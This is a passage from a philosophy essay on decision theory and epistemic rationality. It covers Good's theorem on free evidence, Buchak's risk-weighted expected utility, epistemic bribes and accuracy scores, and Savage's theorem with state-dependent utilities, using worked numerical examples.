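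In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize the total income of the United States. Giving each state the tax regime that maximizes that state's income can't produce a lower total than imposing a single regime on all of them.

The two totals are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence shows. Taking the umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 40%. If the forecast were right just 60% of the time, a prediction of rain would raise the chance to only 39%. The walker would leave the umbrella at home anyway, so the forecast would be worth nothing to her.

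The theorem doesn't guarantee that evidence will help on a given day. There is a 14% chance that the more reliable forecast will make the walker carry her umbrella on a dry day, which lowers her utility by 0.4. But there is a 24% chance that it will save her from getting wet, which raises her utility by 0.6. The gain outweighs the loss on average, since 0.24 × 0.6 − 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.088, which is the difference between 0.788 and 0.7.

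Pettigrew also derives the theorem from the Sure-Thing Principle. Whichever forecast the walker hears, she will consider the choice she then makes at least as good as the one she would have made without it. The Sure-Thing Principle therefore implies that she should be willing to listen now. So Independence gives an agent who cares only about her goals a reason to inform herself.

### What the theorem assumes

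Getting the evidence must take no money or time and must not make the agent miss other opportunities. It also must not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry for later, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

The agent must also expect to update her beliefs by conditionalization, so that her new probability for any claim is her old probability for it given the evidence, and then to choose the best act. If she expects someone to tamper with her brain so that she draws the opposite conclusion, she has a good reason not to look at the evidence. Skyrms shows that the evidence doesn't have to make her certain of anything, as long as her present probabilities are the average of those she expects to have later. Fallenstein compares Independence to this same rule about belief.

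In the standard version, the agent learns exactly one of a fixed set of answers and can tell which one she has learned. Ahmed and Salow argue that real observation may not be like this. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and you can only see where it points to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. You can buy a bet on "odd" or "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, you think each has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. After looking, you will always think the wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one and buy the losing bet, so you would do better not to look. The example depends on your being unable to tell exactly what you have seen, since otherwise you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers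 deny that evidence can be like this.

Good also used Savage's version of decision theory, in which the agent's choice is not itself evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good things are likely to be given that the agent does it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a fairly reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. If she could look inside it first, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Since doing so would be evidence that the opaque box was empty, she turns down a free look.

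The theorem also fails for agents who satisfy all of these assumptions but violate Independence, and philosophers disagree about whether such agents are irrational.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

The best-known philosophical defence of such agents is risk-weighted expected utility theory. Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that three attitudes determine a rational agent's preferences: how much she values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how much weight she gives to the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. Expected utility theory includes only the first two. Under that theory, if someone prefers $5 for certain to a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing, the second $5 must be worth less to her than the first. Under Buchak's theory, she can value both equally and still rationally prefer the certain $5.

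To calculate an act's risk-weighted expected utility, we list its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. We start with the worst utility, and then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25. To someone who values each dollar equally, the coin toss for $10 is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, less than the 5 she can have for certain.

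This agent can make both of the usual Allais choices. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, work with a version in which the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If we give these utilities to nothing, $1 million and $5 million, we get:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
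| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities chooses B and D, while the cautious agent chooses A and D. When the cautious agent starts from certainty, a 1% chance of nothing lowers the weight she gives to getting at least $1 million from 1 to 0.9801. When she will probably get nothing anyway, an extra 1% chance of nothing lowers that weight by much less.

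Buchak regards decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, and she counts an agent's attitude to risk as part of choosing means to ends. An act can lead to a good result in some cases and a bad one in others, so on her view we can know what an agent wants and how likely each act is to bring it about without knowing which act serves the agent best. The agent also has to decide how far a chance of doing well makes up for a chance of doing badly, and Buchak thinks there is more than one reasonable way to do so. If she is right, two agents can have the same beliefs and utilities, choose differently, and both be instrumentally rational.

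It is less clear that the theory explains what people do in the Allais problem. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that the theory applies only if we describe outcomes in full. Winning a million dollars is not a full outcome, because the winner's life could still go many different ways. Option A is then a gamble too, and they find that the theory has trouble producing the usual choices. Buchak offered two answers in *Replies to Commentators*, and Thoma and Weisberg raised problems for both. Their criticism is about how well the theory fits the most famous example, and it doesn't show that an agent who follows the formula is irrational.

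### Turning down a free forecast

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, showed that if an agent weighs risk in this way, it can be instrumentally irrational for her to look for more evidence before deciding, even if the evidence is free. This happens when the risk that the evidence will mislead her outweighs the benefit of it guiding her well.

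For example, a second walker has the same beliefs and utilities as the first but uses r(p) = p². Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7² = 0.49 to her, so without a forecast she takes the umbrella, which is worth 0.6 for certain. Suppose she can hear a forecast that is right 70% of the time. If it predicts dry weather, the chance of a dry day rises to about 84%. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 0.71, so she leaves it. If the forecast predicts rain, she takes the umbrella.

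Before she hears the forecast, listening is therefore a gamble, with a 9% chance that she gets wet, a 42% chance that she carries the umbrella, and a 49% chance that she has a dry day without it. This gamble is worth 0.91² × 0.6 + 0.49² × 0.4 = 0.593, slightly less than 0.6, so she prefers not to hear the forecast. For the first walker, the same forecast raises expected utility from 0.7 to 0.742.

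The second walker does accept some evidence. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, listening to it is worth 0.94² × 0.6 + 0.56² × 0.4 = 0.656 to her, so she listens.

The same thing happens in the Allais problem. Suppose the cautious agent is about to choose A, but can first learn whether she is in the 11% of cases where A and B differ. If she learns that she is, B becomes a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, and she will choose it over the certain million. If she learns that she isn't, the two options are the same. So getting the evidence is equivalent to choosing B, which is worth 0.9901 to her now. She prefers A, so she would rather not know, and would give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to avoid finding out.

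Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Peter Wakker proved a general result of this kind in 1988. Under any theory that allows violations of the Sure-Thing Principle, an agent should sometimes avoid free evidence if she predicts her own later choices and takes them as given. Together with Good's theorem, this means that Independence separates agents who always accept free evidence from those who sometimes refuse it, as long as the other assumptions hold.

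The result also covers people who dislike unknown probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet they choose, so these preferences violate the Sure-Thing Principle. Pettigrew shows that in one of the two choices, people with these preferences will pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that agents sensitive to unknown probabilities are also vulnerable to a money pump under very general conditions.

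Buchak concluded that an agent's practical and epistemic goals can conflict. The second walker would have more accurate beliefs on average if she listened to the forecast, and she might have an epistemic duty to listen even though it doesn't serve her other goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow doubt that defenders of risk-weighting can separate the two kinds of goal so neatly. They argue that if it is rational to weigh risks in pursuing other goals, it should also be rational to do so in pursuing accuracy. An agent who does this will sometimes have an epistemic reason to avoid evidence too, because the evidence might make her beliefs less accurate.

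### Whether this is a defect

Many people will think that refusing free evidence suggests something is wrong with these preferences. The money pump for Independence makes this objection more precise. Suppose the cautious agent holds B. Before she learns whether she is in the 11%, a dealer offers to replace B with A for a fee of 0.005 units of utility. She accepts, because A minus the fee is worth 0.995 to her and B is worth 0.9901. If she then learns that she is in the 11%, the dealer offers to replace A with B for another fee, and she accepts again, which leaves her with B minus two fees. If she isn't in the 11%, she gets the same million that B would have given her, minus one fee. Either way, she would have been better off keeping B.

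This pump works only if the agent doesn't think ahead. A sophisticated chooser, who does think ahead, predicts that she would swap back and refuses the first trade. But the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that sophisticated choosers lose out in another way. Suppose such an agent can choose between A and B, and someone offers her the evidence together with a bonus of 0.005. She knows that if she gets the evidence she will end up with B plus the bonus, which is worth 0.9951 to her, so she refuses and takes A without the bonus. Her strategy is dominated by accepting the offer and then sticking with A, which would have given her A plus the bonus.

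Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a better one is available, and that this makes agents who don't think ahead irrational. Her reply to Briggs depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person at different times is like a series of separate people, each of whom can only decide what to do now. No one can then choose "Accept the evidence and then stick with A", because the earlier self can't make the later self stick with A. Two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, may reach a result that is worse for both. Most theorists don't call either of them irrational, and Buchak thinks the same is true of two selves.

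On the other view, the agent is a single person who lasts through time and can choose a whole plan, so she should be a resolute chooser, who picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. She accepts the evidence and the bonus, keeps A whatever she learns, and loses nothing. She also has no reason to turn down free evidence, since she can ignore it.

Buchak admits that she can't hold both that agents should take their later choices as given and that it is irrational for a person to do badly over time. She thinks these claims fit together poorly anyway. This seems fair as a point about consistency, but giving up either claim raises a problem. If a person's later self is like someone else, there is no longer one agent with a lasting direction. If the agent is instead resolute, she may have to act against her preferences at the time, which is Gustafsson's objection to such agents.

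*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that replies to Fallenstein, traces the dilemma to Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem that an agent must satisfy Independence if she always carries out her plans and each of her choices depends only on what can still happen. The essay defends agents who give up the second condition. It grants that Fallenstein's argument succeeds for an ideal agent who makes a single choice between complete plans, and objects that real agents make many choices as events unfold. But the ideal agent seems to need Independence less than real agents do, because she never reconsiders and so has no later preference for a dealer to exploit.

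Another objection appeals to the standards of epistemic rationality. Pettigrew argued that if the value we assign to an act is an estimate of how good its result will be, then risk-weighted values are bad estimates. Buchak illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, that each pay 100 or nothing. Expected utility theory values each bet at 50, and the cautious agent values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the cautious agent's estimates are less accurate. Their squared errors add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 for the estimates of 50.

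Buchak replies that we use the values of acts to compare them as ways of pursuing our goals, not as estimates. She argues that a measure of accuracy that treats all errors alike presupposes that good and bad cases deserve the same weight. She accepts that her theory can't describe an agent as simply trying to estimate the values of acts accurately. Her reply works if, as she claims, attitudes to risk belong to the choice of means, so the argument about accuracy is unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts that claim.

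An example about saving lives makes the theory harder to defend. *On expected utility, part 2* describes a case in which 1,000 people are drowning, and an agent can either save one of them for certain, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. If each life counts as one unit of utility, the gamble has an expected utility of 10. With r(p) = p², it is worth only 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1, so the cautious agent saves one person. But this gives each person a 0.1% chance of surviving, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all 1,000 would want her to take the gamble.

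The essay adds that if drawing a certain ball from an urn of 100 would save a particular person, Bob, it shouldn't matter whether that ball is ball 1 or ball 2. By moving people from one ball to another, we can turn a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives into a certainty of saving ten. An agent with r(p) = p² has to object to some of these moves, because they affect how many people she saves in the worst case. This is a good reason to be less cautious when the benefits go to many separate people. The argument is weaker when someone is choosing between prospects for her own life, because nobody else has a stake in the gamble.

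### A ranking without a fixed bearing

We might still try to find a utility function for the risk-weighting agent by adding detail to her outcomes, as Fallenstein does for Alice. In Pettigrew's method, we treat the same prize as a different outcome depending on which act it comes from, and build the extra weight for risk into its utility. Buchak tests this on acts such as one that gives a utility of 3 with 30% probability, 5 with 30%, and 6 with 40%. For an agent with r(p) = p², the adjusted utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary average is 4.14, which matches the act's risk-weighted value, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility. If we first subtract 5 from each of the original utilities, which doesn't affect any preference, the adjusted ones become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome has the highest utility again. We therefore can't use the adjusted utilities to work out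 how the agent ranks these outcomes.

Without such a method, no utility function over the prizes represents her choices. In the triangle of lotteries, the direction an expected utility maximizer prefers is the same everywhere, while the direction the risk-weighting agent prefers varies from point to point. For very small changes near a guaranteed $1 million, the agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 acts as though they were 0, 1 and 1, because she gives almost no weight to tiny chances of improvement. Near option D, she acts in line with her actual utilities of 0, 1 and 2. These two directions are 30 degrees apart.

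Fallenstein would say that an agent like this isn't steering in a consistent direction, because what she does at 12:01 can depend on what was possible at 11:59. The resolute chooser's actions do depend on the past in this way. After learning that she is in the 11%, she sticks to her plan and takes the certain million, although she would take the gamble if she faced the same choice afresh. But she has a single ranking of complete plans, which never changes and never leads her to waste anything. It seems reasonable to call this a consistent direction. If so, Fallenstein's claim is too strong, since we need both her utilities and her risk function to describe it.

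A sophisticated risk-weighter has the same ranking of plans but can't always follow it. She sometimes pays to stay ignorant because she expects to choose differently once she knows more. Her earlier and later selves steer against each other even though they agree on how good each outcome is and how much weight to give to risk.

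## Whether rational belief is only a means to an end

If the cautious walker has an epistemic duty to hear the forecast, as Buchak suggests, then epistemic and instrumental rationality are separate standards. Epistemic instrumentalists instead hold that epistemic rationality is instrumental rationality aimed at true belief, or at a person's goals in general.

If rational belief is only a means to an end, an agent's goals might determine what it should believe as well as what it should do. Good's theorem gives this idea some support, but only for evidence that might change what an agent does. People have many beliefs that will never affect their choices.

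### What the norms require and why we should follow them

In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard separates two claims that instrumentalists often treat as one. The first is that epistemic norms have a means-end form, so that to be epistemically rational is to take the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The second is that, whatever epistemic norms require, we have reason to follow them only because, and only insofar as, doing so serves our goals.

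The distinction is like the one between what a law requires and why anyone should obey it. We can know that a law applies only to adults without knowing whether those adults have a good reason to obey it.

A person can accept either claim without the other. David Papineau thinks that epistemic norms require us to take the means to truth, but that their authority comes from both moral and practical considerations. Someone else might think that we should follow the evidence whatever our ends are, but that the only reason to do so is that it helps us get what we want.

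The claim about authority attracts philosophers who want to fit reasons for belief into a scientific picture of the world. Critics object that science can describe how people form beliefs but not what they ought to believe. W. V. Quine and his followers reply that "ought" poses no problem here, because it only means that some ways of forming beliefs serve our ends better than others.

### Beliefs that serve no goal

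In 2003 Thomas Kelly objected that evidence bears on what we should believe even if the truth would serve none of our goals. In one of Côté-Bouchard's examples, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a friend she knows to be extremely reliable tells her that it is milk. It is reasonable for her to believe him and unreasonable to conclude that it is orange juice.

People may even want to avoid the truth. Suppose Max missed the last episode of his favourite series and hopes to watch the rerun without knowing how it ends. A colleague shouts that one of the characters dies. Max now has good reason to believe this, although believing it spoils his evening.

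These cases count against both instrumentalist claims. Epistemic norms seem to have authority over Nancy even if she gains nothing by following them. Her belief about milk also seems epistemically rational even though it serves no epistemic end of hers.

Some instrumentalists reply that all of a person's goals count, not just the goal of knowing the truth about the matter. Perhaps Nancy will one day need the answer for a quiz, or her friendship will suffer if she doesn't believe what her friend tells her. But we can imagine cases in which following the evidence serves none of a person's goals.

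Others reply that goals justify a general policy rather than each belief. Nancy will get more of what she wants over her lifetime if she always follows the evidence, so she has reason to do so even when nothing is at stake. This resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that generally produce the most happiness, and it has a similar weakness. If Max knows he would be better off making an exception this once, it isn't clear how his goals give him a reason to stick to the policy. The reply works best if people are bad at telling when an exception would benefit them.

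Côté-Bouchard points out that both replies defend only the claim about authority. If Nancy's belief about milk helps her win a quiz, it is practically useful, but Kelly's point was that it is epistemically rational. On the means-end account, it could be epistemically rational only if she had an epistemic end, and she has none. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen instead argues that epistemic norms are permissions rather than obligations. That would explain why Nancy needn't form any belief about Delaware, but it wouldn't explain why she may not believe that its state beverage is orange juice.

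### Scoring beliefs by their accuracy

Another way to avoid Kelly's objection is to evaluate beliefs by how well they achieve a fixed aim, whether or not the believer cares about it. Epistemic utility theorists do this by adapting decision theory. They replace actions with possible states of belief, and ordinary utility with a measure of how good each state is from a purely epistemic point of view (*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). Many of them hold that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good.

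The most popular measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Let c(X) be a person's degree of belief in a proposition X, from 0 to 1, and let v(X) be 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. For n propositions, the score is

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c(X) − v(X))²

This is a penalty, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 70% confident of rain gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. (Some writers add up the penalties instead of averaging them, or put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.)

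Squaring the errors removes any incentive to exaggerate. If you are 70% confident of rain and report 70%, your expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you report 100%, it is 0.3. Without squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.3 for reporting 100%, so you would do better to claim certainty.

We can use the score to argue for the laws of probability without mentioning bets or money. Suppose a forecaster is 40% confident that it will rain next week and 40% confident that it won't. One of his opinions will be off by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, so his score will be (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. If he were 50% confident of each, his score would be 0.25 whether or not it rained. For the Brier score and many similar scores, every set of degrees of belief that breaks the laws of probability is less accurate, in every possible case, than some set that obeys them.

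We can use a similar method to decide when to believe something outright rather than suspend judgment. If a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, believing has the higher expected value when your confidence is above W/(R + W). Someone with R = 1 and W = 2 should be more than two-thirds confident before believing, while someone with R = 2 and W = 3 should be more than 60% confident. If both are 65% confident, only the second should believe. So how much people care about avoiding error, relative to believing truths, can affect what they should believe, but not what the evidence supports.

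### Emily and the children

If we should pursue accuracy like any other aim, we may sometimes do better to give up one true belief to gain several others. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described such a case in 2013. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each decides whether to come out based on how confident she is that the first child is there. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out if Emily is certain that the first child is there, but all ten will come out if she is certain that the first child is not there.

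| | Penalty for the child she sees | Penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily believes her eyes | 0 | 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Emily denies that the child is there | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily believes what she sees, she can do no better than 50% confidence about each of the ten, but if she denies what she plainly sees, she can be certain, and right, about all of them. Denying it lowers her average penalty over the eleven propositions from about 0.23 to 0.09. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Most people think taking it would be irrational, although some philosophers think such bribes are occasionally worth taking.

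The result depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, both totals would be 1, and with fewer, Emily would do better to believe what she sees.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that the table leaves out most of Emily's opinions. Anyone with opinions about eleven children is also committed to opinions about combinations of them. One example is the proposition that the first child and one particular child from the summerhouse are either both outside or both not outside. Emily is 50% confident of this if she believes her eyes. If she takes the bribe, she is certain that it is false, even though it is true.

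There are 2,048 possible combinations of children who are outside, and each proposition about the children is true in some of these cases and false in the others. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain that only the ten are outside, but all eleven are. She is completely wrong about every proposition that is true in just one of these two cases, and right about all the others. Exactly half of all propositions are true in just one of the two, so her average penalty is 0.5, the worst possible for someone who obeys the laws of probability. If she believes her eyes, her average penalty is just under 0.25.

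There are ordinary reasons to count more of these propositions than the obvious ones, even if nobody cares about most of them (many are very long combinations of simpler ones). In another example by Joyce and Weatherson, Ankita is sure that there will be one storm this week and gives it a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance of coming on Thursday. Bojan predicts that every day will be dry. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score only the daily forecasts, Ankita's penalties add up to 1.125 and Bojan's to 1, so he seems more accurate. If we also score their opinions on whether there would be a storm at all, his total rises to 2 and hers stays the same.

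The reply doesn't cover every bribe. Joyce and Weatherson concede that it applies only when someone has to become certain of a completely specific falsehood, and they suspect that smaller distortions will often improve accuracy. Suppose Emily can't see whether the first child is there and is 50% confident that it is. If she lowers her confidence to 25%, all ten other children will come out. Even if we count every combination, her expected penalty falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. So a person who cares only about accuracy may still have to believe something that her evidence doesn't support.

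Selim Berker rejects such trades altogether. He argues that whether a belief is justified doesn't depend on whether it would lead to true beliefs about other matters. Joyce and Weatherson think this goes too far. If the forecaster who is 40% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain moves to 50% for each, one of his two opinions becomes less accurate. We can see that the change is an improvement only by considering both together.

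Another way to resist the bribe is to deny that we should always try to bring about as much of a good thing as possible. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes promoting a value from respecting it. You knock before entering a friend's room because that is what respecting her privacy involves, not to produce more respect for privacy. Sylvan holds that epistemic rationality isn't instrumental at all. If accuracy is something to respect, Emily can't make up for denying what she sees by being right about ten other children.

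### Beliefs that make themselves true

The example of the mind-reading children is far-fetched, but people's beliefs often affect whether those beliefs are true. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr imagines that you are about to try a handstand. Your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of succeeding will equal your confidence that you will. If you are 80% confident, you will have an 80% chance.

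Suppose that, given what you knew before, you should be 50% confident after this news. Your expected penalty is then 0.25. More generally, if your confidence is n, your expected penalty is n(1 − n)² + (1 − n)n², which simplifies to n(1 − n). This is zero if n is 0 or 1, and highest if n is 0.5. So if you choose the belief you expect to be most accurate, you should be certain either that you will succeed or that you will fail. Greaves finds this plausible because only these beliefs are sure to match the truth, but Carr thinks it is a mistake.

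Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* gives a more everyday example. Sony has to take a maths course that will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation and badly if he doesn't. He tends to do the preparation unless he becomes too pessimistic, and his history suggests a 50% chance that he will. It seems rational for him to be 50% confident that the course will go badly, which gives him a penalty of 0.25 for inaccuracy however it goes. But if he became certain that it would go badly, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and be proved right, so his expected penalty would be close to zero. If only accuracy mattered, he should therefore be certain that the course will go badly.

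Being cheerfully certain that he will do the work would be about as accurate for Sony as pessimism, because he usually does the work when he isn't pessimistic. It would also be much better for him, but he has no reason to prefer it based on the accuracy score alone. Aiming for accurate beliefs is therefore different from aiming for beliefs that help one succeed, even where both aims favour believing something that goes beyond the evidence.

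Joyce and Weatherson's reply doesn't help with these cases, because the belief in question turns out to be true. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein offer a more general defence. They argue that beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires guide us in making the world fit them. On their view, Sony should judge the accuracy of each possible belief by how likely he now thinks failure is, and ignore the belief's effect on the result. By this test, 50% is the best answer for him, and Emily should believe what she sees.

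Marxen objects with the example of a dealer choosing between two cars that have the same market value today. The new car will lose value once the dealer buys it, and the used car will not. The dealer cares only about what a car is worth, not why, but would be foolish to ignore the effect of buying it. If epistemic rationality aims at accuracy, it seems just as strange to ignore a belief's effect on its own accuracy.

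Carr presents this as a dilemma. If we take the effects of beliefs into account, we can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but we have to give up some plausible norms, such as being 50% confident about the handstand. If we ignore those effects, we keep the norms but lose the explanation of why we should follow them. Carr prefers to keep the norms and look for another explanation.

If we take these effects into account, the most accurate opinions you can have can violate the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition is true. If you are 80% confident that it is true and 10% confident that it is false, she makes it true, and your two penalties for inaccuracy add up to 0.05. If you hold any other opinions, she makes the proposition false when you are more than 50% confident of it and true otherwise. Your penalties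 then add up to at least 0.5 if your two degrees of belief sum to 100%, as probability theory requires.

Richard Pettigrew instead accepts that Emily should deny what she sees. He says we are reluctant to agree because we rely on a rule of thumb, "believe what fits the evidence", which works very well except in bizarre cases. This explanation is less convincing for Sony because cases like his are common. Students, patients and athletes often know that their confidence affects how well they do. The evidence still seems to determine what it is rational for Sony to believe, and the benefits of confidence seem to be a separate matter.

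### Useful falsehoods

A false belief can also help someone succeed. Carr mentions a television comedy in which an out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prisoner. He is more likely to get the part if he believes he won't, because he will then be genuinely afraid.

But it is hard for him to adopt this belief on the grounds that it is useful. He would have to reason that expecting to fail will get him the part, which would give him reason to expect success, and his fear may then go away. He would be better off if his talent agent, who knows how auditions work, told him that he had no chance.

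Even people who can believe whatever they like have to know which falsehoods are useful. Suppose a climber often comes to gaps in the ice, half of them narrow and half wide. She can jump across or take a long way round. Jumping across safely has utility 1, going round has 0.7 and falling has 0. If her beliefs are accurate, a jump succeeds 80% of the time at a narrow gap and 30% at a wide one. If she is certain she will make it, steadier nerves raise both chances by 10 percentage points, but she also jumps at every gap.

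| | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | jumps: 0.8 | goes round: 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Always certain of success | jumps: 0.9 | jumps: 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Certain only at narrow gaps | jumps: 0.9 | goes round: 0.7 | 0.80 |

False confidence helps her at narrow gaps, but she does worse overall if she is overconfident at every gap. To get the best result, she must first judge the width of the gap accurately and then believe something false about her chances. If more than three-quarters of the gaps were narrow, constant overconfidence would beat accuracy. But to choose overconfidence for that reason, she would need to know how common narrow gaps are.

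False beliefs also have consequences beyond the one that made them attractive. If Emily takes the bribe and then buys ice creams for everyone outside, she will buy only ten for the eleven children. To know that a falsehood is worth believing, she would have to foresee every later choice it might affect and what she would have done in each if she had believed the truth.

A belief can sometimes be useful even if it isn't true. If someone offers you $1 million to believe that the number of stars is even, you can tell that the belief would be useful without knowing whether it is true. Natural selection or a well-meaning teacher can also give people helpful illusions that they didn't choose. But you still need accurate beliefs about whether the person will pay, and illusions from natural selection may stop being helpful when people's circumstances change.

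An agent can't work out what to believe from its utility function alone. To compare the expected utilities of holding different beliefs, it needs probabilities for what would happen if it held each of them. If it also chose those probabilities for their usefulness, it would need further probabilities to make that choice. At some point it has to rely on beliefs it holds because of the evidence.

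## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

An agent needs beliefs as well as a utility function to choose an action, so we can't tell from the action alone how much each contributed. Given their utilities, the first umbrella walker takes her umbrella if she thinks the probability of rain is above 1/2, and the second takes hers only if she thinks it is above 2/3. A stranger who leaves her umbrella at home might have the first walker's utilities and expect a dry day, or have the second walker's utilities and think rain is more likely than not.

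We could learn more from each additional choice. Leonard Savage worked out what would follow if we knew how an agent would choose between every possible pair of bets.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are already known. This is reasonable for dice, but not for a walker who has to judge the probability of rain herself. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage found axioms that yield both an agent's probabilities and utilities.

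Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, describe his framework. It contains a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. "Leave the umbrella" assigns "wet" to rain and "dry and free" to no rain. The axioms concern only the agent's preferences between acts. If she satisfies them, there are probabilities p and utilities u such that, for any acts f and g,

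f ≿ g exactly when Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. Only one set of probabilities fits, and the utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit.

We infer the probabilities from bets. If a walker would rather win $100 on rain than on dry weather, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. By comparing rain with other events, such as runs of coin tosses that she considers equally likely to one another, we can narrow down her probability as far as we like. But this assumes that $100 is worth as much to her on a rainy day as on a dry one.

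### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Suppose two workers are offered bets on whether their firm will close. The first thinks the probability of closure is 1/2, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if she lost her job. The second thinks the probability is 2/3, and a dollar is worth the same to him either way.

| | Firm closes | Firm survives |
|---|---|---|
| First worker's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
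| Value of a dollar to her | 2 | 1 |
| Probability × value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second worker's probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of a dollar to him | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability × value | 1 | 0.5 |

A bet that pays x dollars if the firm closes and y dollars if it survives is worth x + 0.5y to both workers, so they make the same choice between any two such bets. If we apply Savage's theorem to either worker, we get a probability of 2/3 that the firm closes, which is what the second worker believes but not what the first believes.

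The problem is general, as Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D*, because we can replace an agent's probabilities with any others that are all above zero, as long as we rescale her utilities in each state to compensate. We could therefore say that everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms has the same beliefs, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to what they value. Savage included axioms meant to make the value of a consequence independent of the state, but the first worker satisfies them.

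We also can't avoid the problem by choosing a prize with a constant value, because it isn't obvious which prize that is. *State-Dependent Utilities* gives an example with two currencies. Suppose a trader makes small bets on an election and thinks each party has a 50% chance. She values a bet that pays a dollar if the left wins the same as one that pays a dollar if the right wins. A dollar will buy 200 yen if the left wins and 100 yen if the right wins. If we assume that dollars have a constant value for her, we infer that she gives the left a probability of 1/2. If we assume instead that yen have a constant value, she values 200 yen if the left wins the same as 100 yen if the right wins, so we infer a probability of 1/3.

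An agent's choices may not even reveal what it considers possible. Someone who won't pay anything for life insurance might be certain that she will survive the year, or she might not care what happens to her money after her death. Baccelli points out that we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it gives a state zero probability or values every consequence in that state equally.

Her goals are easier to recover than her beliefs. Within each state that matters to her choices, her ranking of the consequences and the ratios between differences in utility stay the same whichever probabilities we assign. We can tell that the first worker wants money and how quickly its value to her falls as she gets more, but not whether she favours bets on closure because she expects it or because she would need the money. So we know which way she wants to steer outcomes in each state, but not how much the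 states matter to her relative to each other.

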